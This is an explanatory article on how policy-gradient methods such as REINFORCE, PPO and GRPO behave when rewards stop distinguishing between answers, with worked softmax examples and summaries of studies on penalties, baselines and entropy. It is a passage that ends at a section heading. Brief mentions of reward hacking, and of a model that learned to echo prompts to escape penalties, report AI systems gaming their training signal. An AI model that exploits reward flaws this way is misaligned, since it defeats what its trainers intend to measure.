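# What policy-gradient training does when rewards stop distinguishing between actions

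## Policy gradients, advantages and the ways a reward can be uninformative

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions, without showing it the correct ones. A language model writes an answer to a prompt, the answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Most algorithms used for language models are policy-gradient methods, which use a batch of sampled answers to estimate which direction in parameter space raises the average reward, then take a small step in that direction.

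All of this assumes that some answers score better than others. When every answer scores the same, no update direction is better than any other, and what happens to the model depends on details of the algorithm that seem minor while training goes well.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer and typically gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

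### The policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as this probability distribution, where $\theta$ is its parameters. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training.

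For much of the theory the individual tokens don't matter. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, treat a whole answer as a single action that the policy takes once and that earns one reward. That simplification allows an example small enough to work out by hand. Take a prompt to which the model can give only three answers: A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. Each answer has its own logit. (A real model has astronomically many possible answers, and they share parameters, so a push on one answer moves others in ways this example can't capture.)

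How random is this policy? The usual measure is entropy:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

With natural logarithms, the three-answer policy has an entropy of 0.90. Three equally likely answers would give the maximum, 1.10, and a policy that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. For real models, papers such as *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average it over the answers.

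### From a reward to an update

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. Its gradient is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute for a language model. A small identity gets around this. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big]$$

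The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself produces, so a handful of rollouts is enough to estimate it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built the algorithm REINFORCE on this. After sampling an answer $y$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(r(y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

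Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The number $b$ is the baseline, and $r(y) - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the sampled answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In the three-answer example, a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 raises the logit of the sampled answer by one minus that answer's probability and lowers every other logit by its answer's probability. The table gives these changes before multiplication by the learning rate.

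| Answer sampled | Chance | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

Suppose C is the only correct answer and earns 1, while A and B earn 0. With no baseline, sampling A or B changes nothing, and sampling C applies the update in the bottom row. Since C is sampled a tenth of the time, the average update is (−0.06, −0.03, +0.09), which moves the policy toward C.

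### Zero on average

Now let every answer earn the same reward $c$. The expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = c \sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)$$
$$= c \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y)$$
$$= c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so no change to the parameters can make every answer more likely at once. As a result, the columns for A, B and C in the table each sum to zero when every entry is weighted by the probability of its row. For A, the sum is 0.24 − 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.

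A reward is uninformative if its expected value is the same for every answer, and the expected policy gradient is then zero. Individual rewards can still vary, as they do when a coin flip sets the reward regardless of the answer. A uniform reward is the special case in which every answer gets the same score, whether positive, zero or negative.

The same three lines justify subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward, because the subtracted term has an expected gradient of zero as long as $b$ doesn't depend on which answer was sampled. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for using a baseline, which is that it reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average.

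Training, however, estimates the expected gradient from a finite sample, and that estimate need not be zero even when the expected gradient is. In the table with a constant reward of 1, no baseline and one rollout per update, every row contains non-zero numbers, so the policy moves whichever answer is sampled. The three possible moves cancel only when averaged over many draws from the same policy, but each update changes the policy slightly, so the next draw comes from different probabilities. A uniform reward can therefore move a policy far from where it started, and the sign of the reward determines how it drifts.

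If the baseline instead equals $c$, the advantage is zero for every answer and the policy doesn't change. Two baselines with the same expected gradient can therefore lead to very different outcomes, so it matters a good deal where an algorithm gets its baseline. This can also happen when rewards differ between actions. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) constructed a problem with three actions in which the baseline that minimises the noise can leave the learner stuck on an inferior action, while a noisier baseline leads to the best action with probability one. Their proof is for natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update.

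### PPO and clipping

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, gets its baseline from a value model, an additional network that learns to predict the reward still to come. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the method to solve a different problem. Rollouts are expensive, so it would be convenient to take several gradient steps on the same batch, but doing this naively often wrecks the policy. PPO tracks how far each probability has moved since the batch was sampled,

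$$\rho(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

and maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and clip forces $\rho$ into the interval between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. (For language models the ratio is per token.) Take answer B, which starts at 0.3, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. If B has a positive advantage, the objective improves as its probability rises to 0.36 and is flat after that. If B has a negative advantage, the objective improves as its probability falls to 0.24 and is flat below. In the flat regions B contributes no gradient.

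Clipping limits what the objective gains from moving a probability further, but it doesn't strictly limit how far the probability can move, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. A single large step can overshoot 0.36, and updates on A and C also shift the probability of B. Clipping still makes a large practical difference. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 was a random policy and 1 the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint.

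The probability ratio is exactly one at the first gradient step on a fresh batch, so clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect from the second step, and Lambert says that one to four steps per batch are common. It can then also change the policy's entropy, even when the rewards are random.

### GRPO and the group mean

A value model for a language model is itself about the size of a language model, and it's hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped it. Their method, which they presented in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

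$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this same advantage. For the $t$-th token of answer $i$, GRPO takes PPO's clipped objective with this advantage and subtracts a penalty:

$$J_{i,t} = J^{\text{clip}}_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J^{\text{clip}}_{i,t}$ is the smaller of the two products in PPO's formula, computed with the token's own probability ratio. The full objective averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and finally over prompts. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update on each batch, so clipping had no effect in their run.

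Suppose a group of eight answers contains two correct ones, worth 1 each, and six wrong ones, worth 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, and the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains, so the advantages are zero instead of undefined. Such a group is a zero-advantage group. Its reward has no effect on any single update, whereas in plain REINFORCE without a baseline, the effect of a uniform reward is zero only on average.

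The group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, which breaks the condition that a baseline must not depend on the sampled answer. The effect is small. Lambert shows that leaving each answer out of its own baseline only multiplies the centred reward by $G/(G-1)$, or 8/7 for a group of eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the larger side effect of erasing the scale of the rewards. Three answers with scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, as would three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3. Tiny differences in reward can therefore produce advantages as large as big differences do, and the advantages are all zero only when the rewards are exactly equal. Some researchers, including Park and colleagues, leave out the division.

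### The KL penalty

The last term in the GRPO objective holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If the three-answer policy moves from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), its divergence from the starting point is 0.09. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized, and DeepSeek used 0.04. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

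PPO-style RLHF traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective. When two answers have equal scores, subtracting the penalty from the reward can break the tie, because one answer may have drifted further from the reference model than the other. If the penalty is in the objective, the advantages stay at zero and the only remaining gradient pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Lambert reports that many recent training runs on reasoning tasks switch the penalty off. In those runs, a zero-advantage group contributes no gradient unless the trainers have added another term, such as an entropy bonus.

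### Three ways for answers to score the same

The statement that all answers score the same has three readings, and they have different consequences.

A reward may be uninformative because all possible answers score the same. The expected gradient is then exactly zero, and the model can't learn anything about the task from this uniform reward, however many answers the trainer samples.

It may mean that all the answers the policy is likely to give score the same, although better ones exist. Razin and colleagues proved that the gradient then nearly vanishes as well. For a prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1,

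$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected reward, $L$ the length of the answer, $\gamma$ a measure of how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The average reward appears nowhere on the right. A policy that reliably scores badly gets as little gradient as one that reliably scores well. The situation is also common: in three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for this kind of training, Razin and colleagues found a considerable number of prompts with almost no variation in reward and plenty of room for improvement.

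A reward can also be uninformative just because all the answers in one sampled group happen to score the same. In the three-answer example with C as the correct answer, a group of eight contains no C with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 percent. GRPO then makes no update from the reward, even though the expected gradient points toward C. The next group will probably contain at least one C.

Consider a hard maths problem that the model solves once in ten million attempts, with a checker that correctly gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. All 64 answers in a group score 0, and so do all the answers in the next ten thousand groups. The possible answers differ in score, but the ones the model is likely to produce don't. The training log looks the same as it would if the checker marked every answer wrong. Sampling more answers fixes the problem of an unlucky group in the three-answer example,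 but here it would take ten million rollouts on average to see a single success.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a controlled version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The checker would have rewarded a correct path, but the model never produced one, so every reward was zero. Neither a variant of GRPO nor three more elaborate methods designed for sparse rewards taught it the task. The same model learned it once the researchers mixed easier graphs into the training set.

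### Five cases

Research on uninformative and nearly uninformative rewards deals mostly with five situations. The table translates them into the three-answer example.

| Case | Rewards for A, B and C | Expected gradient | A single sampled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant positive | 1, 1, 1 | Zero | Non-zero without a baseline, zero with the group mean |
| Uniformly negative | −1, −1, −1 | Zero | As above, with the direction reversed |
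| Tied in a group | 0, 0, 1, but the group contains no C | Not zero | Zero with the group mean |
| Random | A coin flip for each rollout | Zero, until clipping acts | Usually non-zero, even with a baseline |
| Saturated | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | Close to zero | Small with the group mean, unless the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation |

Only constant, uniformly negative and random rewards are uninformative in the strict sense. Random rewards have a counterpart in psychology, the yoked animal, which receives another animal's outcomes whatever it does. A tied group or a saturated reward model can come from a reward that does separate good answers from bad ones. Whether that difference ever affects the parameters depends on the policy, the group size and the formula for the advantage.

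## The same reward for every answer: why praise and punishment differ

With no baseline, a uniform reward of +1 makes each sampled answer more likely, and a uniform reward of −1 makes it less likely. The average update is zero in both cases, but over a whole training run the two rewards can still produce quite different policies. Most of the reasons follow from the arithmetic of the softmax.

### One update, worked out

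The log-probability of the sampled answer $y$ is its logit minus the log of the softmax's denominator:

$$\log \pi(y) = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiate this with respect to some logit $z_k$. The first term gives 1 if $k$ is the sampled answer and 0 if it isn't, and the second term gives $-\pi(k)$. An update with step size $\alpha$ and advantage $A$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_k = \alpha A \,\big(\mathbb{1}[k = y] - \pi(k)\big)$$

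where $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ stands for that 1 or 0. The new probabilities are proportional to $\pi(k)\, e^{\Delta z_k}$.

The three-answer policy from before gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. We use a step size of 1, which is enormous for a step applied directly to the logits but makes the effects large enough to see. Sampling A and rewarding it with +1 changes the logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Multiplying 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by the exponentials of these changes gives 0.895, 0.222 and 0.090, and dividing by their sum gives 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075. The table lists all six possible outcomes and the entropy of each resulting policy, compared with a starting entropy of 0.90.

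| Answer sampled | Chance | A, B, C after +1 | Entropy | A, B, C after −1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.73 | 0.438, 0.441, 0.120 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.89 | 0.808, 0.110, 0.082 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 1.08 | 0.710, 0.263, 0.026 | 0.69 |

Penalising A, the favourite, brings it level with B and makes the policy more random. Penalising C, a rare answer, strengthens the favourite at the expense of both other answers. C's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.026 and A's rises from 0.6 to 0.71, but B's also falls, from 0.3 to 0.263, even though the policy didn't sample B.

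This happens because a penalty raises the logit of every unsampled answer by that answer's own probability. A's logit goes up by 0.6 and B's by only 0.3, so the odds of A against B move from 2 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. For small steps there is a simple test of who benefits. When the penalty falls on $y$, another answer $k$ gains only if

$$\pi(k) + \pi(y) > \sum_j \pi(j)^2$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two independent samples from the policy give the same answer, which is 0.46 here. If $y$ is the most likely answer, the condition holds for every other answer, because the probability of $y$ alone is at least as large as the right-hand side. If $y$ is very rare, only answers that are already dominant can meet the condition. B does not meet it when C is penalised (0.3 + 0.1 is less than 0.46), but easily meets it when A is penalised.

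### What cancels and what doesn't

Whether the reward is positive or negative, the logit changes average to zero, and the probability changes do too, to first order. At a step size of 1, the average policy still shifts slightly, to (0.582, 0.315, 0.102) after one round of praise and (0.576, 0.324, 0.099) after one round of punishment.

Average entropy falls under both uniform praise and uniform punishment, from 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.84 respectively after one step. Entropy is concave, so policies scattered around a central policy have lower entropy, on average, than the central one. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses every step without changing its length, so for small steps the average loss of entropy is the same for praise and punishment. The most common step, however, narrows the policy under praise and spreads it out under punishment.

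The sign of the reward does affect the feedback from one step to the next. After praise for A, the chance of sampling A again is 0.74, so the next update will probably praise it again. After a penalty on A, the chance is 0.44, so the next penalty is more likely to land on another answer. Praise therefore compounds, while punishment of a common answer corrects itself. Punishment of a rare answer doesn't, because C, at 0.026, will hardly ever be sampled again. The sign matters most when a few updates can settle the outcome. With a small enough learning rate, the difference fades, because no single step changes the sampling chances much and both regimes approach the same random walk in the logits.

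### Committal and non-committal updates

Chung and colleagues studied this feedback by varying the baseline. Subtracting $b$ from a reward of $r$ has the same effect as giving a reward of $r - b$ with no baseline, so most samples are rewarded when the baseline is low and penalized when it is high. They call updates with a low baseline committal, because the learner tends to repeat what it has just done, and updates with a high baseline non-committal.

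The test problems are bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. The first has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner starts with under 1 percent of its probability on the best arm, 12 percent on the second-best and 88 percent on the worst. The variance of the updates is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some value $b^*$, so the baselines $b^* + \tfrac12$ and $b^* - \tfrac12$ produce the same variance. Any difference in outcome must therefore come from something else. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm, but some of the fifteen with the lower baseline settled permanently on the arm with reward 0.7.

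A second, simpler bandit has two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline leaves 2 for the good arm and 1 for the bad one, so the learner gets praise for either choice. Chung and colleagues ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the learners got stuck on the worse arm.

Both experiments used natural policy gradient, which strongly affects how well their results generalize to other algorithms. In the ordinary update, praise for the sampled answer raises its logit by $1 - \pi(y)$, so the steps shrink toward zero as the answer's probability approaches 1. Natural policy gradient divides by the probability, so the sampled arm's logit changes by $\alpha (r - b)/\pi(y)$, which doesn't shrink toward zero. A few unlucky draws in a row can move the policy so far toward the bad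 arm that it may never sample the good one again. Chung and colleagues proved that, for this algorithm, any fixed negative baseline with any step size leaves a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever.

By contrast, they proved that ordinary policy gradient converges in probability to the better arm on the two-armed bandit. In practice, they report, a learner with a negative baseline can still stay near the worse arm for a very long time. They observed this slow escape from a bad commitment with both algorithms, but their proof of permanent lock-in covers only the other one.

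When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, natural policy gradient can converge to an inferior action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2023) proves that subtracting the policy's current expected reward prevents this, given suitable learning rates. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Baselines are usually explained as a way to reduce noise, but the paper shows that the variance of these updates is unbounded with or without one. The group mean in GRPO also estimates the current policy's expected reward.

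In each of these bandits, one arm always gives more reward than the others, so a policy can lock onto the wrong arm. This lock-in comes from giving every sample a positive reward, so it can also happen on a flat bandit, where every arm gives the same positive reward. The policy would then lose variety in its actions but no reward, because all the arms are equally good.

Chung and colleagues also tested a multi-step task, a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 nearby and one worth 1 in the furthest room. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and the lowest one left the agent with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward but never quite settled on the best route.

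### Training a language model only on its mistakes

The closest experiment to uniform punishment in the language-model literature worked surprisingly well. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split ordinary training with verifiable rewards into two halves. A checker gave each answer +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. One run updated the model only on the correct answers (positive sample reinforcement). Another updated it only on the wrong ones (negative sample reinforcement), so training never directly encouraged any answer.

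They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is closer to a measure of range, because a model that always gives the same answer does no better with 256 attempts than with one. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

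| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training with penalties alone gained nearly as much accuracy as the full methods, without the loss of range. (The AIME figures at 256 attempts deserve less weight because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 is two problems.) Entropy on held-out questions also stayed close to the untrained model's level under penalties, while it dropped fast when only correct answers counted and fell more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

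Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the experimenters trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, compared with the 94.5 it scored with thinking switched on. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with a token-level version of the calculation above. A penalty lowers the logit of the sampled token and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so probability moves toward the alternatives that were already more likely. Sampled tokens with probability $\pi$ near 1, such as ordinary grammar inside a wrong solution, hardly change, because the update to their logits is scaled by $1 - \pi$. The penalties for a mistake also stop once the model no longer makes it.

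This derivation differentiates the token's probability rather than its logarithm, so every push carries an extra factor of $\pi(y)$, which makes penalties on rare tokens tiny. The loss that Zhu and colleagues trained with divides by the token's old probability, which cancels the extra factor on the first update from a batch, so real training pushes much harder on rare tokens than the derivation suggests.

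### The rewards still distinguished

Leaving the correct answers out amounts to giving them a reward of 0, while the wrong answers get −1. This is the usual reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, shifted down by one, so it is not a case of uniform negative reward.

The praise-only and penalty-only runs had the same objective. Zhu and colleagues write the praise-only loss as minus the total probability of correct answers, and the penalty-only loss as the total probability of wrong ones. For any prompt those totals add up to one, so the two losses differ by a constant and their gradients are identical. Any difference between the runs must have come from how training estimates and applies that gradient, with eight rollouts per problem, several updates per batch and clipping. The comparison amounts to Chung and colleagues' baseline experiment on a language model, with a baseline of 0 in the praise-only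 run and 1 in the penalty-only run.

Praise-only training gives a uniform reward of +1 to all correct answers to a single problem. It strengthens whichever correct solutions it happens to sample, and the others become less likely, which fits the loss of range at 256 attempts. Penalty-only training doesn't directly strengthen some correct solutions over others.

Prompts that the model never solves are the exception. All eight rollouts earn −1, so every sampled answer receives the same penalty. Zhu and colleagues mention that performance declines noticeably if penalty-only training continues for hundreds of updates, but not if praise is kept at a tenth of its normal weight. One possible reason, which would need testing, is that the model gradually stops making mistakes on solvable problems, so the unsolved ones supply a growing share of the updates.

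A much smaller experiment, in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), had the opposite result. It trained models on a single problem, with one rollout per update and no baseline. When a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, a small Llama model learned to solve the training problem every time within about 200 updates, and its accuracy on the full MATH test set rose from about 2 percent to about 40 percent. When the rewards were changed to 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the model almost always got the training problem wrong, and its test accuracy kept falling in nearly every run. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed in the same way.

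The expected gradient is again the same before and after the shift, yet penalties worked for Zhu and colleagues and failed for Hu and colleagues. Noise may be part of the reason. With no baseline, a model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time makes a non-zero update on 10 percent of its samples when only correct answers are rewarded, and on 90 percent when only wrong answers are penalized. Nearly all of the extra updates push down one wrong answer among a vast number, and most of the freed probability goes to other wrong answers. A model that is right more often than not makes fewer updates with penalties than with rewards, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already right 63 percent of the time on the MATH test set. Zhu and colleagues also averaged over a thousand prompts per batch, while Hu and colleagues had one. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor decided the outcome,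 but together they rule out the idea that penalties are a generally safe substitute for rewards.

Later work found the same difference between praise and penalties in other settings. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, using only positive samples in one run and only negative samples in another. Entropy fell rapidly in the positive-only run and stayed higher in the negative-only run, where answers also grew longer and longer. Longer answers don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which studied the number puzzle Countdown, training on negative advantages alone also made answers longer, but the reward stalled.

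### The squeezing effect

Other research blames penalties for destroying entropy, which seems to conflict with the finding that they keep it up. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) proves for a simple classifier that when an update pushes down one output of a softmax, the lost probability goes largely to whichever other output was already the most likely. The paper calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and the punished output is rarer. In the extreme case, every output except the most likely one loses probability. The three-answer policy shows the effect on a small scale when the penalty falls on C.

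Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of answers instead of rollouts, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. They applied it to Pythia and Qwen1.5 models and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response during training. The rejected answers became less likely, as intended, but so did the preferred answers, paraphrases of both, and every other type of response they tracked. The lost probability went to the model's top choice of token at each position, whose total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens were already the most likely when training began, and no one had labelled them as good.

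They tried a counterintuitive remedy: before running DPO, they trained the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would no longer be rare when DPO began penalizing them. The squeezing weakened. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT, used as a judge, chose this model's answers over those of a model trained without the extra step 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent of the time.

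*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple softmax classifier that involves no language, which confirms that the normalisation causes it rather than anything specific to text.

The stored answers in DPO also matter because a penalty, unlike praise, gets stronger as it takes effect. The push on an answer's logit has size $1 - \pi(y)$, which goes to zero as the probability of a praised answer approaches one, but grows toward its maximum as a penalized answer becomes rarer. This is harmless when the policy generates its own training data, because an answer that has become rare stops appearing. With a fixed data set, training keeps penalizing the answer long after the policy has stopped producing it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the corresponding point about REINFORCE, which is guaranteed to behave well under negative rewards only when the training data come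 from something close to the current policy.

Sampling fresh answers doesn't protect GRPO from squeezing at the level of tokens. A wrong solution hundreds of tokens long usually contains some that had a low probability when the model sampled them, and every token in it receives the same negative advantage. The update then pushes hardest against the least likely tokens, and the probability they lose goes to the most likely token at each of those positions.

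PPO and GRPO normally stop penalising a token once its probability has fallen by a set fraction. *BAPO* (2025) reports an experiment that relaxed this limit, so more low-probability tokens with negative advantages entered the updates. Performance got worse and entropy collapsed faster.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing is the underlying cause of GRPO's narrow gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on up to 10,000 problems and found that pass@128 on AIME 2025 didn't keep improving as training went on. Squeezing would produce this result, but the experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that praise for correct answers would too, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two causes. The results of the remedy in *SPS* are better evidence that something recoverable was being lost. Huo and Wang's team alternated GRPO with phases in which the model learned to imitate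 a sample of its own earlier rollouts. On one olympiad benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored ten points higher on pass@128 than with plain GRPO.

The disagreement is partly about how to read a single formula. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) contains the same expression as Zhu and colleagues for what a penalty does to the unsampled tokens, a logit increase proportional to each token's current probability. Zhu and colleagues take it as a gentle redistribution guided by what the model already knows. *Anchored Policy Optimization* calls it a "rich-get-richer" dynamic that starves valid but less likely lines of reasoning. Both descriptions can be right, because the outcome depends on which token takes the penalty. In the three-answer example a penalty on the favourite raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.98, while a penalty on either of the others cuts it to below 0.70.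 A model that makes its mistakes confidently should become more varied under punishment, and one whose mistakes are mostly long shots should become less so. (The general rule involves a covariance between probability and advantage.)

### Large penalties on near-certain failure

In their work on path-finding in star-shaped graphs, Prakash and Buvanesh ran into much larger penalties than those discussed so far. One method they tested, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, trains a model to get at least one of $N$ attempts right. It weights each sample by a factor that depends on the estimated probability of failure, and this factor becomes very large when failure is nearly certain.

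Prakash and Buvanesh examined the problem on medium-sized graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which a plain variant of GRPO could learn. With the best-of-N method and a light KL penalty of 0.001, the model's answers quickly grew longer and turned into the same characters repeated, and the model never solved a graph. A stronger KL penalty, starting at 0.1 and decaying to 0.001, kept the text intact, but the success rate stayed at zero. They attribute the breakdown to the size of the negative gradients.

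Ren and Sutherland offer a possible reason why the output becomes repetitive. As a model's distribution becomes more peaked at its top choices, repeated phrases become easier to sample, and once a string has occurred a few times, the most likely continuation is often the same string. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't measure where the probability went, so this is a conjecture about their runs, but it would explain why a huge penalty on nearly everything can produce one monotonous output rather than random noise.

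These runs are the closest published comparison to a uniformly punished language model, though the weights were far larger than a reward of −1 would give, and whether the text degenerated depended on the KL penalty. The runs show what strong, nearly undirected punishment can do to a small model, but not that mild uniform punishment would have the same effect.

This differs from cases in which a dull output did score best. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model trained with several penalties, for repetition, lack of diversity and similar faults, which together outweighed any positive reward it could earn. The model began to echo its prompts. The paper concludes that echoing incurred the fewest penalties, and reports that the penalties were then cut by 60 to 75 percent. The rewards in that case still differed between answers, and training moved the model toward the ones that scored higher.

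### Subtracting the mean

To run their experiment, Zhu and colleagues had to disable their training software's default normalisation of advantages. This normalisation includes subtracting the mean, which would have turned every −1 into 0.

GRPO also subtracts the average reward within each group of answers to one prompt, so a reward shared by the whole group cancels out, whether it is positive or negative. A uniform penalty therefore has no effect that could build up over successive updates. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, a group of entirely wrong answers doesn't directly reinforce those answers either.

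Subtracting the group mean also removes any constant shift in the rewards, even when they differ. Changing the checker's scores from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 ruined the runs by Hu and colleagues. The same change would have no effect in GRPO, because the group mean would also fall by one.

A trainer can unintentionally reintroduce the uniform penalty. Some recent methods add a fixed offset $\delta$ to the group mean to put more weight on failures, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the resulting advantages for rewards of 1 and 0. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of $1 - p - \delta$ and each wrong one gets $-(p + \delta)$. Every answer therefore receives $-\delta$ when the whole group is wrong ($p = 0$) or the whole group is correct ($p = 1$).

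## Groups of answers that all score the same

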